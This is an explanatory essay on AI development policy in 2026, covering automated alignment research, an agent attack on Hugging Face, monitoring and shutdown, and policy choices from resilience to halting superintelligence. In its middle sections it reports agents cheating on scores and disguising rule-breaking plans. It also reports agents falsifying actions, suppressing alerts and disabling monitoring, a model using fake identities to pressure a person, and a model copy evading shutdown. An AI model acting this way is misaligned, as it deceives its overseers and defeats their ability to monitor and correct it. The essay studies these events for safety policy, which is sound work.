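The agents also compared well with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for each of those faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas. Each of the agents' winning methods was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they are better researchers than people.

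The experiment most relevant to future systems used a weaker AI to correct a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a training method that raised the safety score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive, but it was trying to raise this particular score, so the 65% may overstate how much safer the model would be in real use.

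Some of the automated researchers also cheated. Monitors caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in some it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined AI might tamper with the scoring, as many of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

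The larger limitation is that agents can improve a score only after somebody has identified the fault and built a test for it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during this kind of evaluation. It found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make this more than 100 times less likely. Automated researchers could now try to improve that score, but before the attack no such score existed. They can therefore shorten the last step of the correction loop, changing practice, but people still need another way to notice new kinds of failure. Some failures may also appear only when agents work for days, which would make each trial much slower than 30 minutes.

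*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a further danger, which could arise even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, and people and AIs might overlook the same mistakes. A company could then become confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults they could measure.

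### Why people could still stop these agents

OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score, and they do not seem to have had the goal of staying running. According to Wijk and colleagues, some even volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, to collect information for the others. That people stopped these agents easily is therefore weak evidence that they could easily stop an AI that tried to keep running.

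The agents also left a fairly honest record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified actions, but these were small and seemed to be aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning, so it would be less useful against a model that learned to hide its plans.

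Some evidence already suggests that monitoring could become harder. According to Bonta's lawsuit, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving harmful software. Anthropic said the model was very difficult to divert from the attack, even after it was told that it was dealing with real people.

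People were still able to end all of these tests. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that people can recover from failures of AIs that don't seriously resist correction, but provide little evidence about whether they could recover from failures of a more capable AI that does. Even under these favourable conditions, shutting down the model behind the Hugging Face attack took longer than OpenAI first thought. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. They were searching only their own company's systems. If an agent had copied the model to computers elsewhere, they might never have known whether they had found every copy.

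## How should AI be developed if some mistakes cannot be undone?

If a developer might never find every copy of an AI that turns out to be harmful, it has a reason to learn more before deploying the AI, even if waiting is expensive. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how such a reason should affect a decision.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher considered whether to build on a wild area when people expect to learn more about its value later. If people wait, they can still build there in ten years, but they can't get the wilderness back if they build now and regret it. Waiting therefore has an extra value, a kind of option value, because people can still act on what they learn.

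Suppose that a new AI system would bring benefits of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 4%. (These numbers are invented.) Deploying it now is worth, on average,

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

so it seems worthwhile. But suppose the developer could wait until it knew whether the system was safe, and that waiting would use up 2 of the 10. It would then deploy only a safe system, and waiting would be worth

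0.96 × 8 = 7.68

which is nearly five times as much. Now suppose people could stop a harmful system early and limit the loss to 20. Deploying now would be worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20, or 8.8, and waiting would be the worse choice. The chance of harm is 4% in both cases, so the only difference is whether people can correct the mistake. The two choices are equally good if the loss is 48.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. With a possible loss of 200, deploying after waiting and learning nothing would be worth 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 200, or −0.32, so the developer would do better not to deploy, which is worth 0. If the chance of learning the truth is q, waiting is worth 7.68q. This exceeds the 1.6 from deploying immediately only if q is above about 21%.

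A small trial may be better than either choice. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale takes as long as waiting and always reveals whether the system is safe. A safe system would bring an extra 0.2 during the trial, and a harmful one would do 20 in damage, so the trial would be worth about 7.1. Waiting alone would be worth only 3.8 if it had an even chance of revealing whether the system is safe. But if a harmful AI could escape from the trial and do the full damage, the trial would be a critical try, and its value would be slightly negative.

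People who disagree about how to develop AI mostly disagree about how large the loss could be, whether anyone could limit it, and whether waiting would teach them much.

### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Adoption is especially slow where errors are dangerous, which leaves time to find faults.

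Narayanan and Kapoor also think that much of the protection against harmful AI has to come from outside the model. A model that helps write an email may be unable to determine whether the email is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check for suspicious links whoever wrote the message. People can also limit an AI's permissions, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs even if it is not perfectly aligned.

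Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, as Wildavsky did. Governments would prepare for harm by, for example, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts and helping defenders to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies. They expect such limits to be hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and they worry that a fault at one of those companies would affect everyone who depended on it. They consider a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence a speculative risk whose probability nobody has a sound way to estimate, so they favour measures that would help whether or not the risk is real.

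In terms of the example, they think the loss would usually be closer to 20 than to 200, and that people learn about a technology mainly by using it. They later qualified this in a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a much more alarming forecast, published in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025. The two groups agreed that a very strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that alignment was unsolved, and that people should not let AI control critical systems.

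The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for relying on resilience and slow adoption. The company's own staff cut off the agents, as a resilient organisation should. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents attacked during a test, before anyone had chosen to use them for real work.

### Halting the path to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. They want an international treaty that puts the most advanced computer chips under supervision. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that the limit on unsupervised chips could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because otherwise people could eventually build a superintelligence with fewer chips. If a country built an illegal data centre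 and ignored every warning, they think other countries should destroy it.

They suggest using the halt to find ways of making humans more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment. The halt would have no fixed end. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would keep today's AI applications available, so people would lose only future benefits.

If the possible loss in the example is 20,000 instead of 200, deploying now is worth about −790. The developer should then refuse to deploy even if it has almost no chance of learning more. The 21% threshold applied only because deploying without learning more had a positive value. Yudkowsky and Soares think that value is far below zero, so the objection that a halt might teach people little does not defeat their case. If a halt does teach people little, though, it might last a very long time.

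Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, in a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### Proceeding by stages

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development without stopping it, because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet within six to twelve months.

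He proposed three steps in September. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of 2023, so they would have had little to do with the extra time. Now, he argues, they could use an extra year or two to study models that show such behaviour. This is the example's condition about knowledge, and it is a good argument for slowing down now instead of in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that studying even these models reveals too little about a model that could overpower humanity.

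On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out another version of the policy. It recommends that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model (one of the most capable). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

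The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, measure how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that measure passes a set limit. The programs that score a model should not have access to its reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its plans. Developers should also keep records that no agent can alter and use monitors that pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of the model.

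OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before the public uses it. OpenAI also says developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

The difficulty with a safety case is deciding how to argue that a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could argue that today's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a more dangerous model, they would have to show that their safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. The paper says the methods for showing this are still at an early stage, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

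A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.

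The larger the possible loss, the more accurate a review must be. Suppose a review passes every safe system but misses 10% of harmful ones. In the original example, waiting for this review is worth 7.68 − 0.004 × 200 = 6.88, so an imperfect review is still very useful. If the loss is 20,000, waiting for the same review and deploying what passes is worth 7.68 − 0.004 × 20,000, or about −72. At that loss, deploying a system that passed would be justified only if the review missed fewer than 1% of harmful systems.

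### Which conditions are binding?

Almost none of the conditions that would stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model are law.

| Condition | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Binding in California |
| Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce major risks, and the European Commission can require them to withdraw a model | Binding in the European Union |
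| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Voluntary |
| OpenAI requires safety reviews between stages of development | Voluntary |
| Companies follow ten US government practices for preventing and handling incidents in training and testing | Voluntary |
| All developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Proposed by Amodei |
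| All developers keep within limits on how far AI surpasses people | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Proposed in a bill by Sanders and Casar |

Neither the Californian nor the European law requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model. California's law does make some voluntary promises binding, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for the Californian law and kept a separate safety policy. A company can therefore leave its most demanding promises out of the framework it is legally required to follow.

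Amodei wants more of this to be compulsory. In June he called for mandatory testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The government could block models it judged unsafe.

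The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* explains that the waiting period would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait allows only four. Even 90 days would be a moderate delay if a new generation took four months to build, but if AI cut that time to a week, the wait would make up most of the time between generations. Anthropic's voluntary version is therefore a weak limit when AI greatly speeds up development, which is the case that worries Amodei, though he says the company may lengthen the wait.

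Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems during the delay. This shows that a company can use extra time well, but these fixes aren't evidence that the next model will be aligned.

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed capability limits that could rise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour to pass the first limit. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts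 that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

Governments have mostly offered advice. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October recommend that a company resume training only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That leaves the decision to people who lose money by waiting. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements either, but hopes its work will lead to formal standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

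Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's decision to admit four groups in November but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

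The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken bone into a death. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

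1. An AI safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

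It follows that we should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They do not apply it to precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't help to produce more dangerous scalpels.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that the first premise is false because safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased danger, a brief period when danger was ahead could be enough for a disaster.

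Other critics propose reducing the damage a failure causes, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, and that some harm, such as death, is permanent. They accept that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slipped.

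A third group looks beyond the first failure and may argue that a larger failure would teach people more, that AI's benefits outweigh the harm, or that later disasters will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last point with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen, or that preventing an early one would leave them unchanged. Making AI look safe might also attract money and bring the final disaster sooner. But they agree that this case is complicated.

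A similar argument does apply to forest fires. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by 10 a.m. the next day. In dry forests where small fires had regularly cleared the ground, dead wood and young trees built up, and later fires burned hotter. Foresters now sometimes light small fires on purpose.

Whether AI is similar depends on how well a safety measure works on stronger systems. Suppose AI passes through a weak stage and then a strong one. Without the measure, the weak AI has a 50% chance of failing badly. If it does, people take warning, and the strong AI has only a 10% chance of causing a much greater disaster. If it doesn't, that chance is 50%. The total chance of the greater disaster is then

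0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 30%

Now suppose the measure cuts the weak AI's chance of failure to 10% but does nothing to make the strong one safer. Fewer people get the warning, and the chance of the greater disaster rises to 46%. If the measure also halves the danger from the strong AI, that chance falls to 23%. In this example, the measure has to reduce the danger from the strong AI by about 35% to be worth having on this ground alone.

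The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a patch that hides a fault in today's models without removing its cause, but not to give up on safety generally, partly because its first premise claims so much. As the arithmetic of repeated risks showed, disaster is not certain if the risk falls fast enough for its total over time to stay finite, although nobody knows whether AI developers can achieve this. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody, as they did in 2026, or cause small failures on purpose in a sealed test.

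The puzzle also supports halting development more than it supports carelessness. If the climber is bound to fall, the best response is to get her down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

### Three objections to delay

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A year of delay would save about as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.07 percentage points, counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today and not future generations.

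A year's delay would therefore be justified if it reduced the risk by more than this, but would do harm for no benefit if it didn't reduce the risk at all. Supporters of delay need to explain what people would do with the year, as well as how large the disaster could be. A halt limited to more powerful models would do less harm than these figures indicate if people could find many of the cures with AI they already had.

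Delay may also achieve little if rivals continue. Suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%, and it falls only to about 15% if one company stops. Society loses few benefits, because the other four can provide most of them, but the company that stops may lose its customers. This is a reason for common rules, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it asked for them. Caution can also take computing power as well as time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

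Governments are rivals too. Alberto Romero describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* how President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is large enough to allow much more caution.

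Rival countries have sometimes stopped dangerous activities together, at least for a while. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance. A treaty on AI would need a comparable way to detect secret training. Supervising chips might provide one, though software is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

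The third objection is that a ban can itself be hard to reverse. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Engineers later found ways to make the sonic boom quieter, but the ban was still in force in 2025, when Trump ordered its repeal. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could be much harder to end, and could become a form of lock-in, because the authority that enforced it would have great power and might not want to give it up.

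Lifting a ban could also be dangerous. If the same money bought twice as much computing every two years, developers could buy 32 times as much at the end of a ten-year ban on large training runs as at the start. AI might then advance several generations at once, and safety methods that worked before the ban might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this by also restricting chips and research, but that makes their treaty broader and harder to leave.

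However, a pause need not last for decades. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The biologists had limited the pause to a short list of experiments, set a date to meet, and had a way to contain the organisms. AI developers don't yet have such reliable containment, but legislators could copy the other two features by specifying which training is forbidden and having the law expire unless they renew it.

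A bad ban can do enormous and permanent harm, especially to people who die waiting for a cure, but unlike extinction, it leaves people alive to campaign against it.

### Which belief favours which policy?

| Belief about AI mistakes | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| People can nearly always limit the damage | Deploy widely and build resilience |
| Some damage would be permanent, but tests on weaker AI will reveal the danger in time | Proceed by stages, with conditions for stopping |
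| Some damage would be permanent, and tests will not reveal the danger in time | Halt the path to superintelligence |
| People will gradually lose the ability to correct AI | Limit what people hand over to AI, and keep human skills and votes effective |

Few people are certain that any one row is correct. In the original example, suppose a harmful system might cause an unstoppable loss of 200, but otherwise people could limit the loss to 20. Waiting to learn whether the system is safe is better than deploying now if the chance of the larger loss is above about 16%. If the larger loss is 20,000, a chance of one in 700 is enough. Someone who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore still support some delay, provided that people would use it to learn whether the AI was safe.

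Some measures are useful under every approach in the table. Reporting incidents and giving outside evaluators real access would help a resilient society respond, help a cautious developer decide when to stop, and help enforce a ban. But people cannot put off choosing between the approaches in the second and third rows forever, because somebody has to decide whether to train the next, more powerful model.

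Proceeding by stages is also no different from simply proceeding unless some result would make the developer stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. A developer could answer this objection by publishing, before each stage, the test results that would make it stop, and by letting someone who gains nothing from continuing decide whether those results had occurred.
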